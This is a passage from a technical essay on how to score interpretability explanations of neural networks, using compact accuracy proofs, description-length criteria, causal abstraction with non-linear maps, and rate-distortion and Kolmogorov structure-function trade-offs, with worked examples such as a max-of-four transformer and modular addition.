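Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measurement in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They derive a program from an explanation of a network. The program reads the network's weights and outputs a number $b$. They also prove that $b$ never exceeds the true accuracy of any network with the same architecture when the program is run on that network's weights. This proof, combined with a record of the program's run on a particular network, proves that the network's accuracy is at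 least $b$.

The size of the explanation is the length of this proof. Gross and colleagues approximate this length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run, since the general argument is short by comparison. The fidelity is the tightness of the bound, measured as $b$ divided by the true accuracy. Proving that the accuracy is at least zero takes no work, while running the network on every input takes the most work and gives the exact accuracy.

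Every explanation leaves out parts of the network, and the proof sets those parts to the values that would reduce accuracy most. An idealised explanation therefore doesn't score higher for performing better than the network. Nanda's five-frequency formula for modular addition had a lower task loss than the network it described, but in a proof, any gap between the two could only lower the bound on accuracy.

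### The largest of four numbers

The test case is a small transformer that reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and must output the largest. It has one attention head and no layer of neurons. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random seeds, and their average accuracy was 99.92% over all $64^4 \approx 16.8$ million possible sequences.

In these networks, the attention head gives each of the four positions a weight and outputs a weighted average of what it copies from them. The weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in the number at that position, so the largest number dominates the average. The order of the numbers and the direct path that bypasses the head hardly matter.

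The brute-force proof ignores this mechanism and runs the network on every sequence.

A second proof, called cubic, uses the fact that the head computes a weighted average. If no single smaller number can make the network answer wrongly, no mixture of smaller numbers can either. So the proof only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (which the head uses to compute its attention), and one other. There are fewer than 90,000 such combinations. The proof assumes the worst-case order of the numbers.

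The shortest proofs, called sub-cubic, avoid going through all combinations of three. Larger numbers get more attention, so these proofs can treat all numbers well below the maximum as one group and check only the worst case. Some of them also replace the table of attention scores with a low-rank approximation. The approximation is nearly exact because the table's largest rank-one component is about 620 times as strong as the next.

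| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank attention scores | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% | $2^{12}$ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. The first sub-cubic proof needs 16 times fewer operations than the cubic proof but loses another 25 points.

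The last row shows how much the bound depends on how worst cases are handled. Suppose the network's margin for the right answer is $f(x,y)+g(y,z)$. A lower bound that is quick to compute adds the minimum of $f$ to the minimum of $g$, but these may occur at different values of $y$, which no single input can produce. If $g$ depends mostly on $y$ and little on $z$, one can average $g$ over $z$, add the average to $f$ before minimizing, and bound the small remainder separately. This step doubles the guaranteed accuracy with about the same number of operations. It uses the explanation, because it relies on knowing which quantities barely vary, but someone also has to think of it. A loose bound can therefore result from either a poor explanation or an unskilful proof.

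Gross and colleagues also compared different networks under the same type of proof. The bound tended to be tighter for networks whose attention scores were closer to rank one. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, closeness to rank one accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness. The same explanation therefore fits some training runs better than others, and the bound partly reflects this difference.

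### Work instead of bits

The last column of the table counts the numbers one would still have to measure after accepting the structure the proof assumes. For brute force, the count is one score for each of 64 possible outputs on each of $64^4$ sequences, or $2^{30}$. Gross and colleagues found that proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to be shorter, and treat this as suggestive evidence that understanding makes proofs compact.

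The dimensions given, however, imply that the network has only 8,320 weights, or about $2^{13}$. The cubic proof leaves more numbers unexplained than that, and the $2^{12}$ in the fourth row is still about half the number of weights. The explanation shortens the work of checking the proof. The weights already take few bits to send, as does the text of the brute-force proof, which amounts to "run these weights on everything".

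This makes proof length a different kind of measure from description length. In a two-part code, the receiver can compute for as long as necessary without adding to the length of the message. *Evaluating Explanations* distinguishes three kinds of simplicity: the number of entities an explanation posits, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. None of the three includes running time. Gauderis and colleagues see this as a weakness of standard complexity measures, which assume unlimited computing power and so model people poorly. They point to epiplexity, a recent measure for observers with limited computing power, as an alternative. A level of description that takes fewer bits may still take as much work to use, and people who want to understand a network need to reduce both.

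### Small errors that add up

Gross and colleagues had trouble making the proofs much shorter. The table of attention scores is a product of several weight matrices. They could approximate this product by a rank-one matrix with little error, but computing it first takes work that a shorter proof would avoid. When they approximated each weight matrix separately, each error was small, but they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee trivial.

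The actual errors mostly don't combine like this, but the proof must include a reason why they don't. Gross and colleagues speculate that often there is no short reason. The errors look like noise, and noise may cancel without any structure that an explanation could describe. VPD's language-model decomposition had a similar problem with adversarial masks. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for heuristic guarantees about typical cases. That would make explanations of larger networks look better, but $b$ would no longer be a proven lower bound.

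They also could not shorten the part of the proof about copying, so they had to multiply out the matrices involved. They attribute this partly to not understanding how the network copies 64 numbers through a 32-dimensional space.

### Later proofs

The max-of-four network has no layer of neurons, but Yip and colleagues applied the same standard to the neuron layer of modular addition networks. Checking that layer on $n$ inputs by brute force takes work proportional to $n$ times the number of weights. They aim for a proof that takes work proportional to the number of weights plus $n$. For a layer with 512 neurons, activations of 128 numbers and 12,769 inputs, that would be roughly 78,000 operations instead of 837 million, ignoring constant factors. They also conclude from this approach that if further analysis doesn't compress the explanation, it hasn't reduced the number of free parameters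 in that component.

Proofs can also help to choose between rival explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* describes a case in which two teams studied how networks learn group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition, and proposed mechanisms that each seemed valid but contradicted each other. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) converted earlier explanations and a new one into proofs, and found that the new one gave tighter bounds with more compact proofs. Because the new explanation was better on both measures, the comparison didn't require a tolerance for how much looser an accuracy bound could be in exchange for a shorter proof.

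In all this work, people wrote the proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to proofs for larger models and proposes deriving them from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary trained on several layers at once. It does not show how to turn its analysis of what attention heads copy into a formal compact proof.

### Parts, wiring and interpretation

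A proof scores an explanation indirectly, through what it guarantees about accuracy. Gauderis and colleagues score the explanation itself. They treat a network as a diagram in which boxes compute functions and wires carry values between them. The total cost of an explanation based on such a diagram is

$$L = L(\text{wiring}) + \sum_{\text{parts}} L(\text{part}) + L(\text{interpretation}).$$

The first two terms make up the representation complexity, which depends only on the diagram and the code. The last term is the interpretation complexity, the number of bits needed to describe how the parts' functions translate into terms a person understands. This number depends on the reader, since a specialist in trigonometry needs less explanation of a sum of cosines than most people do.

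Their threshold for fidelity is that a reader must be able to reconstruct the function of each part from its explanation, with an error of at most $\varepsilon$. Matching the network's outputs is not enough, and neither is a true but empty description such as "a mathematical function". They argue that if the reader can reconstruct every part, the behaviour of the whole follows. This is right when the reconstructions are exact, but when each part may be off by $\varepsilon$, the errors can accumulate, so a tolerance for the parts doesn't determine the tolerance for the whole. In the max-of-four proofs, the worst-case accumulation was enough to make the guarantee worthless.

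They choose the least complex explanation whose error is below this threshold, instead of minimising the sum of complexity and corrections, because a trained network has no measurement noise. Minimising the sum can select a short but badly wrong explanation if its errors take few bits to list, whereas the threshold excludes it. *Evaluating Explanations* in effect uses the sum, since it calls an explanation "hard to vary" if no small edit increases its log accuracy minus its complexity. If both terms are in bits, such an explanation is a local minimum of the two-part code's length, so several quite different explanations of one network could qualify.

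Splitting a part usually shortens the total description of the parts but lengthens the description of the connections between them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes two extremes. A diagram can have a single variable whose function is the entire network, or about a billion variables, one for each neuron, with functions as simple as a dot product. The best level in Gauderis and colleagues' sense is somewhere between these, at the point where further splitting would add more to the description of the connections than it would remove from the description of the parts.

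Their animal-and-colour classifier shows one such step. An intermediate version of the diagram takes 1,824 bits, and its colour path also reads four values from the animal path. Cutting this connection removes one wire (16 bits) and eight weights (64 bits), leaving 1,744 bits in the final version. The cut leaves the classifier's behaviour unchanged only if those eight weights were zero. Otherwise, the change in behaviour has to fit within the tolerance.

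To decide whether a rewrite is an improvement, Gauderis and colleagues propose a parsimony criterion. With the same method of interpretation before and after, the new diagram is at least as good if

$$L^{\text{rep}}_{\text{old}} - L^{\text{rep}}_{\text{new}} \;\ge\; L^{\text{int}}_{\text{new}} - L^{\text{int}}_{\text{old}},$$

where "rep" and "int" stand for representation and interpretation. The 80 bits saved by the cut would be a bad bargain if the new parts took 100 more bits to interpret. The inequality follows directly from the definition of the total cost, so it holds for any code.

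### What the parsimony criterion guarantees

It is harder to show that a lower total means a shorter explanation. Gauderis and colleagues prove that the total is an upper bound on the shortest possible length of the explanation, using three assumptions:

- Explaining the network through its parts gives the same result as explaining its behaviour directly.
- Translating something into human terms can't produce more information than the thing and the translation method contain together.
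- Describing the whole never takes more bits than describing the parts and the wiring.

The third assumption is reasonable if $L$ means the length of the shortest possible description, but it can fail for a fixed code. It fails in the paper's example, where the weights of the undivided classifier take 2,048 bits and the parts and wiring together take only 1,744. The proof is therefore about ideal description lengths, which nobody can compute, so any actual count has to use a practical code.

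An exact rewrite that lowers the bound on the total also doesn't shorten the explanation of the whole. By the paper's definitions, that explanation depends only on the method of interpretation and the network's behaviour, which an exact rewrite leaves unchanged. The rewrite shortens the derivation of the explanation from the parts. A shorter derivation may still be valuable to someone who has to follow it.

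Interpretation complexity is difficult to measure, so Gauderis and colleagues look for a condition under which one can ignore it. They propose a code that gives shorter descriptions to parts that people find easier to interpret, perhaps sparse or low-dimensional ones. If the code ranks representations in the same order as their ease of interpretation, every rewrite that saves representation bits also satisfies the criterion. But to design such a code, someone has to judge in advance what people find easy to interpret, and counting bits was supposed to replace that judgement. Gauderis and colleagues present the link between compression and human understanding as a conjecture, and say that their formal results don't depend on it.

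They also need the wiring to stay manageable, so they cite a theorem that every efficiently computable function breaks down into polynomially many pieces, each with a small, fixed number of inputs. The theorem guarantees only that such a breakdown exists. A trained network may compute the function differently, and a polynomial number of pieces may still be too many for a person to follow.

The paper reports no experiment in which the criterion selects a level of description for a trained network. The classifier is an invented example, and the paper argues that interpretation complexity doesn't rise at the final step but doesn't quantify it.

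### The translation has to be paid for

Without the interpretation term, almost any short explanation can be made to fit. The clearest evidence for this comes from causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm.

In one task, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something away, and a language model has to name the recipient. A proposed algorithm has a single internal variable, the order in which the names appear, and uses it to pick the answer. To test the algorithm, researchers run the model on one sentence and replace the part of its activations that supposedly holds the variable with the corresponding part from its run on another sentence. If the model implements the algorithm, its answer should change as the algorithm predicts. The fraction of correct predictions is called interchange intervention accuracy.

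The test needs an alignment map, which locates the variable in the activations. Researchers usually restrict this map to a rotation of the activation space, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. They assumed that the set of possible inputs is countable, that each layer keeps all the information about the input, that each layer can lead to every possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

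The proof works because such a map can do the computation itself. In effect, it can identify each input from its activations, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and write back activations that make the remaining layers produce that output. For addition modulo 113, a map that stored the answers as a table would need about 87,000 bits, while the rule takes 320 bits. If we count only the rule's bits, the explanation looks equally short for every network.

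Sutter and colleagues showed that researchers can train such maps in practice. For the naming task, they used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a small reversible neural network as the map. The algorithm fitted perfectly even when the language models had random weights and could not do the task. In another experiment, a three-layer network decided whether two pairs of inputs were both equal or both unequal. With the most complex map, the algorithm correctly predicted the results of over 80% of interventions on an untrained network. The main comparison in that experiment used a ten-layer map, which was deeper than the network itself.

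Not every map could be learned. One algorithm for the equality task, which starts by copying the first input, stayed near 50% accuracy with every map tried, probably because the maps were too small. In the naming task, maps trained on one set of names also failed on new names. Testing on new inputs can therefore show that a map has memorised its answers, although maps in the other experiments generalised to unseen data.

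The complexity of the map needed for a good fit did depend on how far the network had been trained. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly at every stage of training, including before training began. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect fit only as training progressed, and a rotation came close only in the fully trained model. If the length of an explanation included the description of the map, it would therefore probably shrink as the network learned the task, as a sensible measure should. Sutter and colleagues did not count bits. They mention minimum description length as one of several answers to a similar problem in earlier work, and say that researchers never settled on one.

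Measuring the map's description length in bits puts it on the same scale as the algorithm, but still requires an assumption about how networks store information. Using a code that describes rotations in few bits and other maps in many amounts to assuming that networks store information linearly. If a network stores something on a curve, this code would assign too many bits to the correct explanation.

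Sun and Toneva describe the same problem by comparing networks. They consider all the networks of a given architecture that fit an explanation under the permitted maps, and call the largest difference between them interpretive compression. If any map is permitted, interpretive compression reaches its maximum, because the explanation fits every network and we learn nothing from it about the one in question. "Compression" here means the loss of differences between networks, so a higher value is not better.

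The map between weights and explanation should be counted in the interpretation term of Gauderis and colleagues' scoring formula. The compact-proofs method counts it automatically, because the map is part of the program whose operations are counted.

### Explaining a single decision

A simpler version of the trade-off between size and fidelity came earlier. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, asked which parts of one input, such as the pixels of an image, account for a classifier's score. They keep a set $S$ of input components fixed and replace the others at random. The distortion $D(S)$ is half the expected squared change in the score, and the rate is the number of components kept:

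$$R(\varepsilon) = \min\{\,|S| : D(S)\le\varepsilon\,\}.$$

The rate counts components instead of bits. The result shows which inputs matter but not how the network uses them. It explains one decision, so a different image can require a different set of components.

Even this limited problem is too hard to solve in general. Evaluating one set requires averaging over all the ways of filling in the remaining components, and the number of possible sets doubles with each additional component. Macdonald and colleagues show that for yes-or-no inputs and outputs, deciding whether a relevant set of a given size exists is complete for $\mathsf{NP}^{\mathsf{PP}}$, a class computer scientists believe is much harder than NP. Approximating the smallest set is also hard. Keeping all $d$ components gives a set at most $d$ times larger than necessary, and unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee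 a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

These are worst-case results, and particular networks may be easier. Macdonald and colleagues therefore use a heuristic that gives each component a relevance score between 0 and 1 and minimises the distortion plus a penalty on the sum of the scores. The sum replaces a count of the components kept, much as the L1 penalty in a sparse autoencoder replaces a count of active latents. On two image datasets, the heuristic outperformed established methods, particularly when the explanation had to be small.

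Sun and Toneva cite a proof that finding the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest part of a network that produces its behaviour on a task, is also intractable. The shortest description that researchers report for a network is the shortest their search found, and a better search might find a shorter one with different units.

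## Does the trade-off curve have a preferred point?

A tolerance selects one point on the curve of bits against error, and Gauderis and colleagues leave the choice of tolerance to the user. The choice would be easier if the curve had a sharp bend, with each bit improving accuracy a lot before the bend and very little after it. Most analysts would then stop at about the same place, whatever their exact tolerance. Information theory shows when such bends occur, and some simple sources have none.

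### Bits as the price of accuracy

The rate-distortion function $R(D)$ is the smallest number of bits per item that keeps the average distortion at or below $D$. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, write it as

$$R(D)=\min_{p(\hat x\mid x)\,:\;\langle d(x,\hat x)\rangle\le D} I(X;\hat X).$$

In this formula, $x$ is the original, $\hat x$ is its description, $d$ is the distortion, and the angle brackets denote an average. A code $p(\hat x\mid x)$ gives the probability of describing each original $x$ as $\hat x$. The mutual information $I(X;\hat X)$ is the number of bits the description carries about the original.

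Instead of fixing $D$, one can minimise $I(X;\hat X)+\beta\,\langle d(x,\hat x)\rangle$. The number $\beta$ is an exchange rate, the number of bits worth paying to reduce the error by one unit. It is also the slope of the curve, since

$$\frac{dR}{dD}=-\beta .$$

The function $R(D)$ is convex, so each equal reduction in error takes at least as many extra bits as the one before. These diminishing returns occur for every source, so they don't by themselves identify a preferred point. A point is preferred only if the number of extra bits needed per unit of error reduction rises unusually fast there.

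The standard example of a curve without such a point is the Gaussian source, which produces independent numbers from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. With squared error as the distortion,

$$R(D)=\tfrac12\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D}$$

for any $D$ up to $\sigma^2$. This is the formula behind the 1.9 bits per activation that GPT-2's dense activations would need, in the worst case, at an error of 7%. Every extra bit cuts the error to a quarter and makes the next unit of accuracy four times as expensive, however many bits the sender has already used.

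The elbow that this curve seems to have on ordinary axes comes from the scale of the drawing. With a variance of 1, two bits reduce the error from 1 to 0.06, and the curve looks almost flat from there. But starting the graph at 3 bits and stretching the vertical axis 64 times gives the same picture, with the elbow now at 5 bits. On a logarithmic vertical axis, the curve is a straight line. An analyst may have good reasons to stop at 2 bits rather than 5, but they have to come from what the description is for.

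### A source with three scales

A source can also have layers. In this invented example, each item is the sum of three independent parts: a large one that is $+10$ or $-10$, a small one that is $+1$ or $-1$, and Gaussian noise with variance 0.01. The total variance is $100+1+0.01=101.01$. A simple code sends the sign of the large part, then the sign of the small part, and then describes the noise with an ideal code.

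| Bits | Error left | Error removed by the last bit | Best choice when a unit of error is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101.01 | | less than 0.01 bits |
| 1 | 1.01 | 100 | 0.01 to 1 bit |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 to 133 bits |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 | 133 to 533 bits |
| 4 | 0.0006 | 0.0019 | 533 to 2,133 bits |

With error on a linear axis, this curve has a corner at 1 bit, because the first bit removes 99% of the error and later reductions are too small to see. On a logarithmic axis, the corner is at 2 bits. The first two bits each cut the error about a hundredfold, so the curve falls in a steep straight line until the noise begins, where it becomes much flatter. Two analysts with the same data and the same code could therefore each find one clear corner and disagree about where it is.

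The last column of the table avoids this problem by giving the range of exchange rates over which each number of bits minimises the weighted sum of bits and error. For example, the second bit removes one unit of error, so it is worth sending when a unit is worth more than one bit. One bit is the best choice over a hundredfold range and two bits over a 133-fold range. Each larger number of bits is best over only a fourfold range, as is every number of bits for a Gaussian source. By this test, the source has two preferred points, at one and two bits. The ranges don't depend on the axis or the unit of error, but they do depend on using squared error.

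Corners like these come from gaps between the scales in a source, and a source with several gaps can have several corners. A corner may not be visible on a linear axis. Suppose a source has eight equally likely levels, spaced two units apart, with the same small noise. If each bit splits the remaining levels in half, the errors after zero, one, two and three bits are 21.01, 5.01, 1.01 and 0.01. On a linear axis this looks like the Gaussian curve, because each bit removes about a quarter as much error as the one before. On a logarithmic axis, the error drops sharply at the third bit, when the description fully specifies the level and only noise remains.

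### Clusters that split

The best description can change its units as the exchange rate between description length and error changes. *Deterministic Annealing for Clustering, Compression, Classification, Regression, and Related Optimization Problems* (Rose, 1998) shows this in clustering, where a small set of representatives stands in for many data points. The method uses a temperature $T=1/\beta$, an idea borrowed from physics. At a high temperature, error matters so little that all the representatives sit at the average of the data, in effect forming one cluster. As the temperature falls, error matters more and clusters split.

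Rose calculates when this happens. With squared error, a cluster splits when the temperature falls to twice its variance along the direction in which it varies most:

$$T_c = 2\lambda_{\max}.$$

The split occurs along that direction. For the source with three scales, the formula predicts a first split at temperature 202, when the two large values separate. The small values separate at about 2.02, and at 0.02 the representatives begin to spread out over the noise. The formula therefore predicts two clusters over a hundredfold range of temperatures and four over the next hundredfold range, much as in the table.

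Rose's own example is less tidy. He drew data from six Gaussian clouds of equal variance, placed at random, and lowered the temperature. These are the numbers of clusters he shows:

| $\beta$ | 0 | 0.0049 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 | 0.0156 | 0.0347 | 0.0605 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 19 |

There were five clusters at an exchange rate of 0.0156 and 19 at 0.0605, so six clusters were best over less than a fourfold range. Even a Gaussian source with no structure has a range that wide for each extra bit. Six stands out instead because of the "explosion" that follows. Once the temperature reaches the level set by the variance of the individual clouds, the data have no preferred direction for the next split, and the number of clusters rises sharply.

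A split alone is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the number of clusters is a whole number and has to change in jumps even if the bits and the error change smoothly. Rose reports that the best set of representatives is almost always discrete and grows through such splits. This holds even for a value spread evenly over an interval, which has no gaps between scales. Finding that an optimal description uses seven units at some exchange rate therefore doesn't show that seven units is a natural choice. It would be stronger evidence if seven remained the best number over a wide range of exchange rates. Rose suggests combining the sequence of solutions with a separate validation step that picks the number of clusters.

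### Which errors count

All of these corners depend on the distortion measure. Someone who needs only the small part of the three-scale source would send its sign first and never send the large part. The curve would still have a corner at 1 bit, but that bit would carry different information. Tishby and colleagues' main objection to rate-distortion theory is that choosing a distortion function arbitrarily amounts to choosing the features arbitrarily. Their example is speech. A transcript takes far fewer bits than a recording and keeps all the words but loses the speaker's voice.

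Gauderis and colleagues note that the error in explaining a network can be measured on naturally occurring data or on data from interventions that change the network's internal values. Only the interventions test whether the explanation gets the causes right. The two measurements give different curves for the same set of explanations, and a corner in one may not appear in the other.

The information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues propose instead, replaces the distortion with information about a second variable $Y$ that says what is relevant. It minimises

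$$I(\hat X;X)-\beta\, I(\hat X;Y).$$

At $\beta=0$ the description lumps everything together, and as $\beta$ grows it becomes arbitrarily detailed. The best code behaves as if the distortion were the KL divergence between the distribution of $Y$ given the original and the distribution of $Y$ given the description. If $Y$ is a language model's next token, this divergence is the output error that many interpretability researchers already use. The method derives the distortion from $Y$, but the analyst still has to choose $Y$ and $\beta$. Tishby and colleagues say the trade-off has "no single right solution".

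The bottleneck curve can have a perfectly sharp corner. For example, if a network always adds correctly modulo 113 and $Y$ is its answer, each bit of description can carry at most one bit about $Y$, and a code that sends the answer for a fraction of the inputs achieves this. The curve therefore rises at that rate up to 6.8 bits, the number needed to specify one of 113 answers, and is flat after that. The corner doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but it doesn't show how the network works, because a "clock" network, a "pizza" network and a lookup table all have it in the same place.

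A corner this sharp needs a minimal sufficient statistic, the smallest summary that keeps all the information about $Y$. Useful ones are rare. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that exact ones exist only for special distributions, and *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) gives this as the reason for introducing the bottleneck. In a language model, for example, two contexts can share a description without loss only if the model assigns exactly the same next-token probabilities after both. This seldom happens, so a lossless summary can merge hardly any contexts. Any useful compression therefore loses some information, and the analyst again has to decide how much loss to accept.

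### Do coarse descriptions fit inside finer ones?

Even if the curve has no preferred point, it would help if every longer description began with the shorter ones. An analyst could then read as far as the task required without switching to different units. Information theorists call this property successive refinement.

A Gaussian source is successively refinable. Suppose the sender uses 2 bits per number and leaves an error of $\sigma^2/16$. With an ideal code that error is also Gaussian, so another 3 bits cut it by a factor of 64. The final error is $\sigma^2/1024$, the same as if the sender had planned to use 5 bits from the start. The three-scale source also refines well, because the sign of the large part remains useful at every later stage. Successive refinement is therefore a separate property from having corners, since the Gaussian source's descriptions nest perfectly but its curve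 gives no reason to prefer any of them.

Other sources lose accuracy when the descriptions have to nest. Take a number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best division into two cells is at one half, and the best division into three is at one third and two thirds. Cutting the halves can't produce thirds. Cutting one of them in half gives cells of size ½, ¼ and ¼, and the squared error is about 41% larger than with thirds. Equitz and Cover (1991), in *Successive Refinement of Information*, proved that nesting loses no accuracy exactly when the best coarse description can be derived from the best fine one without going back to the original.

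Cluster splitting produces a family tree, but the clusters need not be nested. The representatives keep moving as the temperature falls, so a cluster's descendants may not cover the same data as their ancestor. *Deterministic annealing, clustering, and optimization* describes the result as a hierarchy of fuzzy clusterings. Matryoshka SAEs impose nesting on a dictionary, which may be why they showed slightly larger error on Gemma.

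### One object instead of an average

Rate-distortion theory describes averages over a source, whereas a trained network is a single object. In 1974, Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a way to separate structure from noise in a single object. Vereshchagin and Vitányi worked out its consequences in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*.

The object is a string of bits $x$. Its Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it on a fixed universal computer. A model of $x$ is a finite set $S$ that contains $x$. To send $x$ with the help of $S$, the sender transmits a program for the set, which takes $K(S)$ bits, and then says which member is meant, which takes $\log_2|S|$ bits. This is a two-part code. Kolmogorov's structure function shows how short the second part can be when the first may take at most $\alpha$ bits:

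$$h_x(\alpha)=\min_S\{\log_2|S| : x\in S,\ K(S)\le\alpha\}.$$

*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* compares the limit on the model's complexity to the rate in Shannon's theory.

Apart from a small constant, the two parts together can't be shorter than $K(x)$, so the curve can't fall below the line $K(x)-\alpha$. To the left of the point where the curve first reaches this line, the model is missing some of the structure in $x$. To the right, each bit added to the model saves exactly one bit in the second part, so the added bits only describe noise. The model at the point itself is the (algorithmic) minimal sufficient statistic. It contains all of the structure and none of the noise, which makes it the closest thing in theory to a privileged level.

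For the addition network with 100 exceptions, the string is the full table of answers, about 87,100 bits. With almost no model, the set is every possible table, and the second part of the description, which picks out the right table from the set, takes all 87,100 bits. With a model of about 330 bits, the set can be "all tables that follow the addition rule except in 100 places", and the second part takes about 1,520 bits. If the exceptions have no pattern, the only way to improve the model further is to add them one at a time. Each adds about 15 bits to the model and removes about 15 from the second part. The corner is therefore at about 330 bits, where the model contains the rule but not the individual exceptions. With 5,000 exceptions the corner is still there, although the second part then takes about 46,400 bits.

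Vereshchagin and Vitányi's main theorem supports the use of compression. They treat a model of data $x$ as a set $S$ containing $x$, and measure how badly it fits by its randomness deficiency, $\log_2|S|-K(x\mid S)$, where $K(x\mid S)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ given $S$. A large deficiency means that $x$ is an unusual member of $S$, so the model leaves out some of $x$'s structure. The addition table, for example, is extremely unusual among all possible tables. They prove that, among models within any given complexity limit, the one that gives the shortest two-part code also has nearly the smallest deficiency, even if the true model is too complex to qualify.

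The theorem doesn't determine the size. As the limit $\alpha$ rises, the total length of the shortest two-part code never increases, and it eventually falls to $K(x)$. Vereshchagin and Vitányi also show that, within those constraints, every shape of curve occurs for some string, up to small errors that grow with the logarithm of the string's length. The total may drop at once, fall in several steps, or decline steadily to the end. For some strings, it reaches $K(x)$ only when the model contains nearly all the information in $x$, so there is no useful division between structure and noise. They describe such strings as common.

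The curve may also stay level and then drop sharply, which a rate-distortion function can't do because it is convex. For example, a table of answers might look random but come from a 1,000-bit program. Models much shorter than 1,000 bits might barely shorten the table's description, while a model that contains the program is enough to reproduce the whole table. An analyst who stops when extra detail no longer seems to help would stop too early. The same could happen with a network if a partial account of its algorithm predicts little until the last step is included.

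There are two obstacles to using this theory directly. First, no program can compute the curve exactly. A program can run all candidate models in parallel and keep the shortest code found so far, but there is no way to know whether a shorter one will turn up later, and a late discovery can move the corner. Second, the theory's models are arbitrary programs, a much more flexible class than ordinary statistical models, let alone sparse dictionaries. Vereshchagin and Vitányi describe their results as truths in a "platonic world" that can guide work on ordinary models but don't carry over to them directly.

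### What networks' curves look like

The data from networks are partial curves, most of which count active parts or work instead of bits. In their experiments with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), Braun and colleagues replaced all four neuron layers of a small language model with sparse substitutes. They plotted how much the model's predictions worsened against three measures of size: active parts per module, active parts per reconstructed layer, and the total number of parameters in the active parts. VPD did better on all three than transcoders trained in the usual way, on each layer's output. The advantage disappeared when Braun and colleagues matched the training objectives, although VPD still depended less on which objective it was trained for. If the objective can change which curve is lower, it could also move a bend in the curve.

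The choice of axis matters here as much as in the three-scale example. Braun and colleagues report the decomposition's accuracy both as prediction loss and as the share of the original training computation needed to reach the same loss.

| Subcomponents in use | Prediction loss | Equivalent training computation |
|---|---|---|
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
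| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Removing the subcomponents with zero importance does nearly three times as much damage as raising the cut-off from 0 to 0.5 when damage is measured by loss, and more than 18 times as much when it is measured by training computation. The trade-off curve for the same decomposition therefore has a much sharper corner under the second measure.

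Braun and colleagues give a reason to expect a gap between scales. Since the noise from idle circuits matters only in extremely rare combinations, leaving those circuits out should shorten the description enormously and barely raise the loss. If so, the trade-off curve would have a corner where the description includes all the circuits in use and none of the idle ones. The table doesn't show such a clean separation, because removing the supposedly unneeded subcomponents raises the loss by 0.22. Either the model uses these subcomponents or VPD hasn't separated them well enough.

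Sparse dictionaries show little sign of a corner as they grow. Each time Leask and colleagues doubled the width of their GPT-2 dictionaries, the error fell, by less at the end than at the start but without a sudden stop. There is one theoretical reason to expect this. If feature frequencies fall off as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, as in Michaud and colleagues' model, and each feature needs one latent and contributes error in proportion to its frequency, the error left after the $N$ most common features is roughly proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.7, every doubling would remove 29% to 38% of the remaining error, whatever the dictionary's size. Like the Gaussian curve, this one is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Real dictionaries improve less regularly, but if feature frequencies vary smoothly, there is no width at which improvement should suddenly stop.

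The clearest corner is in Gross and colleagues' proofs about the network that finds the largest of four numbers. Going from the first sub-cubic proof to the cubic one raises the guaranteed accuracy by about 6 percentage points for each doubling of the work. Brute force takes another 22 doublings and adds less than 5 points in total. The corner is still there, but milder, when error is plotted on a logarithmic axis: each doubling divides the remaining error by about 1.6 before the cubic proof and 1.2 after it. A corner at the cubic proof is plausible, since that proof uses the main fact about the mechanism and brute force uses none. But these are just three proofs that people happened to think of, and a clever proof between the cubic one and brute force might move the corner or remove it.

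An imperfect search can create false corners in the same way. In Rose's example of six Gaussian clouds of unequal size, a standard clustering algorithm got stuck at a squared error of 12.5 in 80% of 25 runs and reached 6.4 in only one, while annealing reached 5.7. If each size is run only once, a twofold difference in error could be due to luck, and a graph of the results could show a bend that isn't in the true curve.

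The VPD runs with increasing capacity all used the same penalties, which set how accuracy is weighed against size. The stable number of parts found in those runs therefore doesn't show that the curve has a preferred point. Similarly, in Rose's method, all the representatives collapse into one at a high temperature, even when thousands are available.

### One decomposition at many resolutions

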